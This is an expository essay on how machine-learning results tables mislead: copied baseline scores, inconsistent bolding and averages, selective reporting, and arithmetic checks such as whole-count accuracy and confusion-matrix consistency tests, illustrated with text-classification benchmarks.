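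*BertGCN* contains these scores. In the caption, Lin, Meng and colleagues say they ran all models 10 times, so the row appears to be their own work. However, the learning rate of 0.00004 is not in their paper. The only encoder learning rate they give is 0.00001, for the encoder inside their combined model, and they give none for the plain RoBERTa baseline.

Scherp and colleagues use RoBERTa to argue that scores can differ by several points "despite using the same learning rate". Their runs at 0.00004 scored 3.0 points higher than the *BertGCN* row on 20 Newsgroups and 4.4 points higher on Ohsumed. If the *BertGCN* baseline was trained at 0.00001 instead, the learning rates differed, which may explain part of the gap.

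The origin of the second row is less clear. Two independent experiments would rarely agree to a tenth of a point on all five datasets, so copying is the most likely explanation. The survey also prints the Yu, Li and Feng row with two decimals, the second always zero, as it would be if the numbers came from a table with one decimal. But neither the survey nor *BertGCN* shows whether Yu, Li and Feng copied the scores or, if they did, whether they said so. A mistake in compiling the survey could also have produced the match.

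*BertGCN* contains a similar match. Its scores for SGC, a simplified graph network, are 88.5, 97.2, 94.0, 68.5 and 75.9. The SGC paper, *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), reports the same five means, also over 10 runs. If Lin, Meng and colleagues copied them, their caption is wrong for that row, but it could be right if they reran the original code with the original seeds. A provenance column would have shown where the scores came from in both cases.

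### How a weak baseline spreads

Whatever its origin, the shared RoBERTa row affects how good two new methods look. RoBERTaGCN is the version of BertGCN that contains RoBERTa.

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, shared row | 83.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 70.7 | 89.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, run for the survey | 86.80 | 98.19 | 97.13 | 75.08 | 88.68 |
| RoBERTaGCN | 89.5 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 |
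| AM-RoBERTa | 90.32 | 98.97 | 98.12 | 73.89 | 89.75 |

On Ohsumed, RoBERTaGCN scores 2.1 points higher than the shared row and AM-RoBERTa 3.2 points higher. Both score lower than the RoBERTa that Scherp and colleagues trained, by 2.3 and 1.2 points respectively, even though RoBERTaGCN had access to the test documents during training. On 20 Newsgroups, AM-RoBERTa's lead shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.5 when the survey's RoBERTa replaces the shared row. On MR, however, the shared row is 0.7 points higher than the survey's result. Because these comparisons combine experiments from different teams, they cast doubt on the gains on Ohsumed but don't show that the new methods are worse.

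Suppose a third team copies the whole table from the AM-RoBERTa paper and adds its own method. Readers who look up its figure of 70.7 for RoBERTa on Ohsumed will find the same number in two earlier papers. All three figures may come from one experiment, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. Each team also has little reason to question a low baseline, but would probably scrutinize one that was too high because it would make the team's own method harder to publish.

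Authors can break a chain of copied scores by tracing each score to the experiment that produced it and citing the paper that first reported it, instead of the latest one to repeat it. Readers who find identical rows in several papers are safest counting them as one measurement.

### 769 papers on machine translation

The most detailed count of copied scores comes from machine translation, a neighbouring field. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers published at the main language-processing conferences from 2010 to 2020, all of which compared at least two translation systems. Nearly all used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely machine translations match human ones.

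Marie and colleagues found that few papers before 2015 compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. They counted a paper only if there was evidence of copying, so the real share may be higher. Meanwhile, the share of papers that tested whether a difference was statistically significant peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply from 2016.

The two trends are connected because the usual tests need each system's output for every sentence, which a copied score doesn't include. The counts don't show how much of the decline in testing is due to copying, since authors can also skip the test when they have all the outputs. In text classification, McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap need the individual predictions, but a copied accuracy still allows a rough test that treats the two results as if they came from separate test sets.

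For papers that copied scores, Marie and colleagues also checked whether the compared systems had used the same data, prepared the same way. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of all papers claimed that a method was better although the data differed. Only about 40% of papers copied scores, so nearly every paper that did so had this problem. Thirty-eight papers (17.4%) based their conclusions on BLEU alone, copied scores, compared systems that used different data, and used neither a significance test nor a standard scoring tool.

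Marie and colleagues tested how much such differences matter. When they changed only how the scoring program split words and handled punctuation, the BLEU score of one system's Chinese-to-English translations rose from 36.6 to 39.5. They also trained an English-German system several times with different limits on sentence length in the training data, a filtering step that papers rarely describe. Lowering the limit from 120 tokens to 60 reduced BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6.

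These percentages apply to translation, not text classification. BLEU depends on more scoring choices than accuracy does, so copying scores is probably riskier in translation, but differences in training data and preprocessing can distort comparisons just as much in either field. Marie and colleagues encouraged researchers in other areas of language processing to make a similar count. The survey's exclusion list covers papers whose scores don't fit a common table. Many of those papers may have compared their own rows fairly, so the list can't serve as that count.

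### Two scores in one paper

The same method sometimes has different scores in two tables of one paper. *BertGCN* reports an accuracy of 89.5 for RoBERTaGCN on 20 Newsgroups in the main table and 94.7 in a smaller table that tests two training strategies. Both can be correct, because the first was measured on the test set, which consists of later posts than the training set, and the second on validation posts drawn at random from the training set. Lin, Meng and colleagues explain this in a footnote. An author who missed the footnote and copied the 94.7 would place RoBERTaGCN above MHGAT, the survey's leader on 20 Newsgroups.

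Tables can also disagree because of seeds. One table may contain the mean of ten runs and another a single run, as in the study of persuasive arguments by Gong and colleagues. Older runs can also cause disagreement, because authors often improve their code while they write a paper and may update the main table but not the ablation study.

Such a mismatch can change how much a component appears to help. Suppose the full method scores 87.2 in the main table but 86.9 in the ablation table, where removing one component lowers the score to 86.8. The component adds 0.1 points in the ablation table, but it seems to add 0.4 if the reader uses the full-method score from the main table, and 0.3 of that comes from differences between the runs. Readers should compare ablation scores only with the full-method row in the same table. If there is no such row, or if the two full-method scores differ without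 explanation, the authors need to state which runs and documents each table uses.

### Printing both scores

Marie and colleagues would allow copied scores only where they are unavoidable and were computed in exactly the same way as the scores they are compared with. They also require identical data for any claim that one method is better. These rules would exclude much of the survey by Scherp and colleagues if applied strictly. The survey is still useful, because errors of a point or two in some rows would not hide a ten-point gap between word-count methods and encoders on MR. Errors of that size could account for a half-point gain, so researchers who claim one need to rerun the baseline that the claim depends on.

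Rerunning a baseline avoids mismatched data and scoring but risks undertuning it. Printing the published score and the new one in separate rows, each with its source, guards against both problems. If the two agree to within the variation between runs, readers have some assurance that the set-up is right and the baseline was tuned well enough. If the new score is lower, the authors may have made a mistake, as Lin, Chen and colleagues did when they first ran BERT on long court cases. If the new score is higher, the published one was probably weak, and the proposed method has to beat the new one.

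Authors who can't explain a gap between a baseline's published score and their own rerun should compare their method with the higher score, provided it uses the same split and metric. This may be slightly unfair to the new method, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be a little too high, but using the lower score would let authors benefit from their own failed reruns.

When computing time is short, authors can rerun the strongest baseline and copy the rest. They can then check the copied rows by running a linear SVM, which trains quickly and gives the same score every time. Scherp and colleagues report its settings (TF-IDF weights, hinge loss and a regularization strength of 1) and its accuracy, for example 67.40 on Ohsumed with single words. An author who gets a clearly different number with the same settings probably has different documents, labels or preprocessing, and should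 find the cause before copying other results from that column.

Authors can also make their own results safer to copy by publishing the predicted label for every test document. Later researchers could then compute any measure they need and run a paired test against the method without training it themselves.

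## What bold type and averages signal

A table of ten methods on five datasets has fifty scores, and authors use bold type, and sometimes an average column, to direct readers to the ones that matter. Either can mislead readers about which method is best, even when every score is correct and comparable.

### One column, four rules

Most authors bold the highest score in each column. Others bold the highest score within each group of methods, only their own method's scores, or every score they can't distinguish from the highest. The table below applies each rule to the same six MR accuracies from the survey by Scherp and colleagues, as if they appeared in a paper introducing ConTextING-RoBERTa.

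| Method | Group | Highest in column | Highest in group | Authors' own method | Not distinguishable from highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, up to three-word phrases | Word counts | 77.35 | **77.35** | 77.35 | 77.35 |
| BERT-base | Language models | 86.61 | 86.61 | 86.61 | 86.61 |
| DeBERTa-base | Language models | 89.98 | 89.98 | 89.98 | **89.98** |
| T5-base | Language models | **90.10** | **90.10** | 90.10 | **90.10** |
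| TextSSL | Graph methods | 79.74 | 79.74 | 79.74 | 79.74 |
| ConTextING-RoBERTa | Graph methods | 89.43 | **89.43** | **89.43** | **89.43** |

The last column uses the rough test for copied scores, which requires a difference of about 1.4 points between two MR accuracies near 90% for the difference to be significant.

T5 is the only winner under the first rule and one of three under the last. Bolding by group marks the SVM as a winner, although it is almost 13 points behind T5. Bolding only the paper's own method highlights ConTextING-RoBERTa, which ranks third of the six. That rule is the most misleading, because readers normally take bold to mean "best". Writing "ours" beside the method's name would identify it without implying that it is the best.

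Bold type can also mislead software that reads papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HighlightBench*, showed images of tables to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that processes images and text, and asked it for the highest value in a column. They made seven versions of each table: one with no marks, three with bold, underlining or highlighting on the right answer, and three with the same marks on a wrong one. Accuracy rose when the right number was marked and fell when a wrong one was, and most of the model's errors were marked numbers. The model could still read the tables: in every version, it gave the value of a specified cell correctly 94.5% to 96.5% of the time. The experiment covers only one model and no human readers, but it gives researchers a reason for caution when they use a model to collect the best scores from many papers.

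### Faults in bolding

When two methods tie, some authors bold only their own score. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* describes a table its author reviewed, with the values altered but the gaps kept. The table compared a new model with two older ones on six measures. The new model tied with the best older score on two measures, led by 0.1 and 0.2 on two others, and trailed by 0.4 and 0.6 on the rest. The paper's text counted the ties as wins and called the two losses "comparable performance", although they were larger than the gains. Bolding ties on both sides would give the new model four bold scores and the older models four in total, but bolding them only in the new model's row would leave the older models with two.

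On MR, two single-run accuracies that round to the same tenth of a point differ by at most three sentences, which is too few to matter. Authors sometimes cite unprinted decimals to defend bolding only one of two tied scores, but a difference this small doesn't justify it.

A baseline can also have the highest score without being bold. *A Modest Proposal* mentions authors who leave such scores in plain type, and others who move them to a different part of the table, where they are no longer compared with the proposed method for bolding.

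Moving a row in this way is one example of a more general problem. Almost any method can get the best score in a narrow enough group, such as "graph methods without a pretrained encoder". A group is useful if it reflects a restriction that users face before they choose a method, such as having only 32 labelled sentences or no graphics processor. Few users are restricted to graph methods, so a bold score in that group is little help in choosing a classifier.

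Some groupings are also a matter of judgement. Scherp and colleagues placed HBGL, which uses BERT and a tree of labels, among the sequence-based methods because it has no separate network for the tree. That choice did no harm, because HBGL would not have had the best score in any column of the hierarchy-based group. Authors can check their own groupings the same way.

Bold type also marks a lead of 0.1 points the same way as a lead of ten. In the most detailed study of this problem, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined 347 medical-imaging papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% bolded the best method's results, but only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers (on outlining structures in an image) included a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was one point, and the median test set for classification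 had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated, for each paper, the probability that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them.

These estimates depend on how often two models are right about the same images. The papers didn't report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other data, and their conclusions held when they tried higher and lower ones. The percentages are probably too high for text classification, where the five common benchmarks have between 2,189 and 7,532 test documents. The percentages also measure how often the evidence for a win is weak, not how often authors bold the wrong number.

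No study appears to have counted misplaced bold type in text-classification tables. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) made a broader count, using GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 9.3% of these, or about 0.4 per paper, were in tables or figures. Human experts confirmed 83% of a sample of the flagged mistakes. The count for tables and figures combines wrong calculations, faulty captions and contradictions with the text, with no separate number for bolding errors.

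Finally, authors may change their rule for bolding from one table to the next. If they bold the highest score in the main table but only their own rows in a later one, readers will assume that the unbolded baselines in the later table scored lower. Stating the rule in every caption prevents this. Scherp and colleagues state theirs once, in the text, so someone who turns straight to a table won't see it.

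### Two slips in a careful survey

Scherp and colleagues bold the best score in each family of methods and underline the second best. Two cells in their table of hierarchical results break this rule. Both are in the sequence-based family and concern micro-F1:

| Dataset | Bold score | Higher score left plain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science (scientific papers) | HBGL, 87.36 | HiGen, 87.39 | 0.03 |
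| RCV1-V2 (news stories) | HYDRA, 87.79 | HLPD, 88.22 | 0.43 |

The table gives no reason to exclude either of the higher scores. HLPD's macro-F1 on RCV1-V2 is underlined as second best, so the ranking included that row.

The first slip also affected the text. Scherp and colleagues write that HyILR, a hierarchy-based method, beats the sequence-based methods on Web of Science by "a slim margin of 0.12", which is HyILR's 87.48 minus HBGL's 87.36. The margin over HiGen is 0.09, which makes no practical difference.

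The second slip matters more, because a reader who looked only for bold type would choose the wrong method for RCV1-V2. HLPD's lead of 0.43 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is almost four times the standard deviation of either method's runs and the test set has 781,265 documents. The slip does not affect the survey's main conclusion, because both methods are sequence-based.

Slips like these are easy to make when authors set bold type by hand and keep adding rows to a table. A short script that bolds the highest score in each group would prevent them.

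### Winning columns by luck

Readers often judge a method by how many columns it wins, but winning four out of five is weak evidence that it is better. Suppose a new method and BERT are equally good and chance decides each of five columns independently. Of the 32 possible sequences of winners, one gives the new method all five columns and five give it exactly four. Its probability of winning at least four columns is therefore 6/32, or about 19%.

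The probability is higher if the columns aren't independent. For example, a method that does well on R8 tends to do well on the closely related R52. If the same method always won both, a given method's probability of winning at least four of the five columns would be 25%. Separate columns for micro-F1 and macro-F1 on the same dataset have a similar effect, since a method that does well on that dataset can get bold scores in both.

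Adding variants of the proposed method greatly increases the probability that it wins most columns by chance. Suppose a table lists three variants that are all exactly as good as the one baseline. One of the three will have the highest score in a column with probability 3/4, and together they will win at least four of five columns 63% of the time. Authors can avoid this by choosing one variant on validation data and counting only its wins.

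More datasets make the count more reliable. The sign test compares two methods by their number of wins, and according to Demšar's table, a method needs to win on nine of ten datasets for a significant result. But a count of wins ignores their size. A method that wins four columns by 0.1 points and loses the fifth by five points would be a poor choice for most users.

### Average columns

An average column reflects the size of each gap, but it creates other problems, the simplest of which occurs when methods have scores on different datasets. The survey has no average column, but adding one would create this problem. BERT-base's average would cover all five single-label datasets, while the average for the graph method DADGNN would leave out 20 Newsgroups and Ohsumed, where it has no scores. Those are two of the three datasets on which BERT-base's accuracy is lowest.

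| Method | R8 | R52 | MR | Average of all available scores | Average of these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 98.03 | 96.17 | 86.61 | 87.90 | 93.60 |
| DADGNN | 98.15 | 95.16 | 78.64 | 90.65 | 90.65 |

DADGNN leads by 2.8 points when each method is averaged over all its available scores, but trails by 3.0 points on the datasets the methods share. An average column is therefore meaningful only if every row covers the same datasets. Authors can leave the average blank for incomplete rows or add a second average over the shared datasets.

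One column can also dominate an average over complete rows. AM-BERT, which adds information about keywords and grammar to BERT, scores 0.14 to 1.24 points higher than the encoder model ERNIE 2.0 on four of the survey's five datasets. ERNIE 2.0 scores 2.36 points higher on the fifth, MR. That gap is larger than the other four combined, so ERNIE 2.0 has the higher average, 89.04 against 88.99. Neither the four wins nor the average proves that one model is better, because that depends on whether the user has topics or opinions to classify.

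Demšar advises against averaging results over unrelated datasets but considers it more defensible for closely related problems, such as text-mining tasks with similar properties. An average over R8 and R52 is easier to interpret than one that also includes film reviews and medical abstracts.

Some authors report each method's average rank instead, which prevents one large gap from dominating. However, a method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose a new method and an old one each win five of ten datasets. If they are the only two rows, both have an average rank of 1.5. Now suppose the table also includes three weaker variants of the new method, which beat the old method on the five datasets where the new one does and lose to it on the other five. The new method still ranks first or second, but the old one drops to fifth on the datasets it loses. The average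 ranks become 1.5 and 3.0, although neither method's scores have changed.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) showed in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that extra rows in a table can change the result of a significance test based on average ranks. Using results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets, they compared the same two classifiers in ten tables, each with a different pair of other classifiers. The test found a significant difference between the two in seven tables and none in three. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two classifiers being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test.

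*Naive Automated Machine Learning* (2021) avoids average ranks because they also hide where a method wins and by how much. The same objection applies to ordinary averages, so they can accompany the individual scores but not replace them.

### Columns chosen after the results

The calculations about luck assume that researchers chose their datasets before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that they test their method and an equally good baseline on eight datasets and report only five. Their method has a 36% chance (93/256) of winning on at least five of the eight, which would let them print a table in which it wins every column. If they had chosen the five datasets in advance, the chance of such a table would have been 3%.

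Choosing a measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. On Web of Science, HyILR has the survey's highest micro-F1 (87.48), while Seq2Tree, a method based on T5, has the highest macro-F1 (82.50). A paper on either method could report only the measure on which that method scores highest. *A Modest Proposal* therefore calls for each field to agree on which measures matter most, instead of leaving the choice to each paper.

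Authors can also do this unintentionally. When the new method fails on a dataset, they may decide the dataset is faulty or unsuitable, but they don't look as hard for faults when the method succeeds. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) warns against rescuing a disappointing result by shortening the running time, reducing the data or leaving out the strongest rivals. A result that becomes significant after such changes is probably invalid, because the authors have in effect run many tests and reported only one.

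It is hard to measure how often papers leave out unfavourable columns. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, checked ten highly cited computer-vision papers for several bad practices but excluded the selective choice of datasets, measures and baselines, because readers can rarely detect it. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting of search and recommendation researchers, lists selective presentation of favourable results among common faults but gives no count.

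Indirect evidence comes from research that uses machine learning to solve equations about fluids. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad results. Selective choice of columns could contribute to this pattern, but so could leaving bad results out of the abstract or never submitting failed projects for publication.

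Selection is harmful even if everyone does it, because it doesn't give all methods the same advantage. Trosten argues that researchers differ in how far they go. The advantage is also unequal within a single table, where the authors choose the columns to suit their own method and not the baselines.

Omitted results are easier to notice when a field has standard datasets. If a paper on single-label topic classification reports R8 and R52 but not Ohsumed, readers may wonder what happened on Ohsumed. Scherp and colleagues found that the choice of datasets varies more in multi-label classification, which makes an omission there harder to notice. Authors can guard against selective reporting by fixing the list of datasets and measures before the experiments and printing every result, in an appendix if necessary.

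### Bolding every tie

If bold type overstates small gaps, one remedy is to bold every method that a significance test can't distinguish from the best. This would stop authors from presenting a lead of 0.1 points as a clear victory, but the rule has its own problems.

Some tables bold the best score on each dataset and every score not significantly below it. With ten methods and five datasets, this takes 45 tests, each dataset's best score against the nine others, and the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. The best score is also partly due to luck, which exaggerates its lead. If all ten methods were equally good, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would leave at least one of them without bold more than half the time.

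Statistical ties also don't always divide methods into separate groups. Suppose three methods score 88.0, 87.4 and 86.8, and a gap must reach 0.8 points to be significant. The middle method is tied with both of the others, but the highest is significantly better than the lowest. If the table bolds the best score and every score tied with it, the top two scores are bold and the third is plain. This suggests a difference between the second and third methods, although the gap between them is not significant.

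Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. At the 10% level, the untuned version was significantly worse than two of the tuned ones, but the remaining version could not be distinguished from either the untuned version or those two. Demšar concluded that the data were insufficient to tell which group it belonged to, not that it belonged to both. Bold type can't express that conclusion, because each score has to be either bold or plain.

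At the usual 5% level, the same follow-up test could not separate even the best version from the worst, so all four would have been bold, although an overall test had already shown that they were not all equally good. Similarly, on R8 the rough test for copied scores can't distinguish the single-word SVM (97.49) from DeBERTa-base (98.30). Both would be bold, even though DeBERTa makes about a third fewer errors.

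The rule can therefore reward weak experiments. Smaller test sets and fewer training runs produce more ties, so a proposed method that scores below the baseline may appear in bold because the evidence is poor.

Counting only significant wins can hide evidence that one method is better. Demšar imagines one method beating another on all of 1,000 independent datasets, never by a significant margin. Any single win could be luck, but it is extremely unlikely that all 1,000 were. A table that bolded only significant wins would have no bold type, despite overwhelming evidence that the first method is better.

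A better compromise is to use different marks for the highest score and for its statistical ties. *Naive Automated Machine Learning* bolds the lowest error rate within each group and underlines the rates that are not significantly different from it or that differ from it by less than 0.01. That limit would be too large for R8, where 0.01 is about half of BERT's error rate, so authors need to set it separately for each dataset. Printing the margin of error beneath each column would also let readers judge the gaps between lower-ranked methods.

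## Checking the printed numbers

Many mistakes in a results table show up in the printed digits. A reader who knows the size of the test set can sometimes tell, without the code or the predictions, that a score did not come from the experiment the paper describes. Most of these checks need only a calculator.

### Whole numbers of documents

In a single run, a classifier labels a whole number of test documents correctly, so its accuracy on n documents must be a whole number divided by n. R52 has 2,568 test documents. If 2,470 are right, the accuracy is 96.18%, and if 2,471 are right, it is 96.22%, so a score of 96.20% cannot come from one run. A score of 96.2% can, because both values round to it. A mean over five runs can be 96.20%, for example if the runs label 12,352 of 5 × 2,568 = 12,840 documents correctly.

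*TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting tables that language models have made up, lists earlier checks of this kind. The best known is Brown and Heathers' GRIM test (2017), which checks averages of whole-number data.

The check is strongest on small test sets, where the possible scores are far apart:

| Benchmark | Test documents | Gap between possible scores, in points | Share of two-decimal scores that one run can produce |
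|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 0.013 | 75% |
| Ohsumed | 4,043 | 0.025 | 40% |
| MR | 3,554 | 0.028 | 36% |
| R52 | 2,568 | 0.039 | 26% |
| R8 | 2,189 | 0.046 | 22% |
| MR, Hugging Face version | 1,066 | 0.094 | 11% |

A score printed to one decimal always passes on all six test sets. Averaging k runs has the same effect as making the test set k times as large, so a two-decimal mean over five runs always passes on the first five test sets.

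In the survey by Scherp and colleagues, all ten scores in the two linear SVM rows pass, as they should, because a linear SVM gives the same result every time. Ten arbitrary numbers would all pass only about once in 27,000 tries, so this is good evidence that the SVM scores come from the stated test sets. The RoBERTa row that the survey credits to the AM-RoBERTa paper is probably copied, and it fails on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups.

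The scores in that row all end in a zero, and copying scores to one decimal place and then adding a zero produces such failures. A program that rounds 0.9620 to 0.962 and then converts it to a percentage would have the same effect. AM-RoBERTa's own row fails on the same four datasets, but its scores don't end in zeros. They are probably averages over several runs, although the survey prints no standard deviation for them.

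A score can also fail the check because the paper used a different test set. An accuracy of 89.40% on MR is impossible with 3,554 test sentences, but 953 correct out of 1,066 rounds to 89.40%. A failed check is a reason to ask where the number came from, but it doesn't show that the score is far off or invented. Passing proves little about a single cell, since 40% of invented two-decimal scores on Ohsumed would pass.

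The check also works for the recall of a single class, where n is the number of test documents in that class. Classes are often small, so one decimal place can be enough. The check doesn't work for macro-F1, which isn't a count divided by a fixed number.

### Several scores from one classifier

Papers on two-class tasks such as spam detection often print accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for the same predictions. If the numbers of positive and negative test documents are known, all four scores depend on only two unknown counts, the true positives (TP) and the true negatives (TN). Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, used this to build a test that searches for whole numbers TP and TN that reproduce every printed score within rounding. If there are none, the scores can't come from the experiment as described.

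A reader can check a small case by hand. Suppose a test set has 20 positive and 30 negative reviews, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.84, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.83.

1. Recall is TP/20. Only TP = 15 gives 0.75.
2. Accuracy is (TP + TN)/50. A value of 0.84 means 42 correct reviews, so TN = 27.
3. The classifier therefore missed 5 positive reviews and wrongly labelled 3 negative ones as positive. F1 is 30/(30 + 3 + 5), or 0.79.

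The printed 0.83 can't be the F1 of the positive class. The F1 of the negative class is 54/62, or 0.87, and the mean of the positive-class and negative-class F1 scores is 0.83. The table probably shows macro-F1 next to recall for the positive class alone. If another row shows positive-class F1, its F1 isn't comparable with this one.

Fazekas and Kovács give a larger example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative documents, which allow about six million combinations of TP and TN. The scores are accuracy, F1 and negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are right). According to the paper, only two combinations fit, TP = 743 with TN = 4,031 or 4,032. Both imply an accuracy of 0.682, but the paper prints 0.6801. This is probably a misprint for 0.6821, which fits both combinations. The test would have caught the error because no combination fits 0.6801.

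Trying every combination is slow for large test sets. A faster method goes through the possible values of TP and solves each score's formula for TN. Because the printed scores are rounded, each formula gives a range for TN instead of one value. For example, with 40 positive documents, 70 negative ones and an accuracy of 0.927, TP = 30 would require a TN between 71.86 and 72.08. The only whole number in that range is 72, which is more than the 70 negative documents, so TP cannot be 30. The scores are consistent if, for at least one value of TP, the ranges from all the scores share a whole number between 0 and the number of negative documents. In the larger example, this means checking 1,001 values of TP instead of six million pairs.

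Cross-validation makes the problem harder because each fold (part of the data) has its own TP and TN. If the researchers pooled the counts from all folds before computing the scores, the test treats the folds as one large test set. If they computed scores for each fold and averaged them, even five folds of ten positive and ten negative documents each allow more than ten billion combinations of TP and TN. Fazekas and Kovács solve this case with integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. It works for accuracy, recall, specificity (recall for the negative class) and the average of the last two, but not for F1, whose formula isn't linear. If a paper doesn't say how many positives each fold had, the program tries every possible way to divide them among the folds.

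Kovács and Fazekas (2023) released the tests as a Python package, *mlscorecheck*, with 17 functions for different experimental set-ups. In their example, a classifier gets 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases right, which gives an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. The package accepts these scores but rejects them if the accuracy is changed to 0.8474 or if the user enters 110 positive cases instead of 100.

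The package also handles tasks with more than two classes, but the test is probably much weaker there. The confusion matrix for 20 Newsgroups has 400 cells, and accuracy and macro-F1 put few limits on their values. Many papers on MR print only accuracy, so there is no other score to check it against. The test is most useful for two-class tasks with several printed scores, and for multi-label tasks with micro-averaged precision, recall and F1, which come from one pooled set of counts.

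Two related checks need no software. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall on the positive class and recall on the negative class, so it can't be higher than both. Macro-F1, computed as the mean of the per-class F1 scores, can't exceed 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the macro-averaged precision and recall. If the reported macro-F1 equals that value, the authors probably used that formula instead.

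### What consistency tests have found

The first of three medical applications that Fazekas and Kovács describe concerns programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Counting those pixels raises accuracy, because any program can tell that they contain no vessels. Most papers didn't say whether they had counted them. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores from 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, and each of the others fitted exactly one. Most of the papers had therefore ranked methods on scores that were not comparable, even though all the papers used the same test images.

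The second application is predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, with 38 positive and 262 negative cases. One paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447 from five-fold cross-validation. Its scores were impossible under all 918 ways of dividing the cases into folds. They would be possible if the authors had first added artificial positive cases, similar to the real ones, to bring the number of positive cases to 244. Adding such cases before dividing the data puts near-copies of test cases into the training data. An earlier team had reached the same conclusion by reimplementing the methods of 11 papers, which took far more work.

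The third application covers ten highly cited papers on skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that could be typos. In one of the remaining papers, a printed accuracy was higher than both recalls, and no assumption that the researchers tried could explain the scores. The other paper averaged its scores over both classes in an unusual way, so its numbers were right by its own definition but not comparable with those in other papers.

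Similar audits have covered research on programs that predict which parts of a software product contain bugs. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) report that their earlier audit found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers. The earlier audit drew on an older tool, DConfusion, which according to Fazekas and Kovács can raise false alarms because it ignores averaging over folds, so the 22 may include some papers without errors. The auditors may also have missed some papers with errors, because incomplete reporting often prevented them from deciding whether a paper had one.

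An inconsistency found by the newer test is certain if the assumptions about the experiment are right. The test doesn't show whether the scores or the description is wrong. In the retina papers the description was the problem, and a one-sentence reply from an author could have settled it.

### Averages, gains and repeated rows

A reader can check an average column by recomputing it. If all the numbers have two decimals, rounding can account for a difference of at most 0.01. A larger difference means that a cell is wrong, that someone updated a cell but not the average, or that the average covers other columns.

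Gains reported in the text also need checking, including their units. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% can be reported as a gain of 4 percentage points, a relative gain of 5%, or a 20% reduction in errors. All three are correct, but a reader who mistakes the 20% for percentage points will badly overestimate the method.

Most of the gains that Scherp and colleagues state in their text match their tables. T5's lead of 2.69 points over BART on MR does, for example, as does the seven-model Llama 2 ensemble's lead of 1.47 over DeBERTa on Ohsumed. A few statements don't:

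| Statement in the text | Numbers in the tables |
|---|---|
| BERT-large improves on BERT-base by no more than 1 point | 1.23 points on Ohsumed, 1.61 on MR |
| RoBERTa's scores on Ohsumed differ by more than 5 points at the same learning rate | 4.4 points at the same rate, 5.2 at different rates |
| Published scores for the same model on R8, R52 and MR differ by no more than 1 point | 2.3 points for RoBERTa on MR |

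The last one matters most because it could make a reader trust a copied MR score more than the table justifies. None of them changes the survey's conclusions.

Counts and percentages are just as easy to check. The survey lists 245,832 documents for DBPedia-298, a set of Wikipedia articles, but the training and test sets add up to 245,862. An 80/20 split of the listed total would put 49,167 documents in the test set, and the table has 49,197, so one digit is probably wrong. In the audit by Destefanis and colleagues, the table of measures gives percentages of 97 papers, but the 16.8% for the Matthews correlation coefficient is 17 out of 101, and 17 out of 97 would be 17.5%.

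Readers can also recompute some significance tests. For example, the p-value of 0.035 for Gemini against Grok follows from the two counts that Ali and colleagues printed.

When a row appears in two tables, its numbers should match unless the authors explain the difference. The survey's own RoBERTa-base runs appear in the main results and in the comparison of learning rates. All five means match, and so do four of the five standard deviations. The fifth, on Ohsumed, is 0.03 in one table and 0.42 in the other. A standard deviation of 0.03 points would mean the five runs typically differed from their mean by about one abstract out of 4,043. The other encoder models in the main table have standard deviations from 0.30 to 2.11 on Ohsumed, so 0.42 is more believable. Using 0.03 in a significance test would make tiny gaps look significant.

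### Automated checkers

Language models can now do much of the tedious work of checking every number. Bianchi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published AI papers. The first call to the model lists possible mistakes, and the second is meant to remove false alarms. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined, or 83%.

To measure how many mistakes the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of them overall and 61.9% of those in tables and figures. These rates allow a rough estimate of how many natural mistakes papers contain. The checker flagged about 0.43 table or figure mistakes per paper. If 83% of those are real and the checker finds 62% of all such mistakes, the average paper has about 0.6. This assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones, and that flags about tables are as reliable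 as other flags. The study doesn't establish either assumption.

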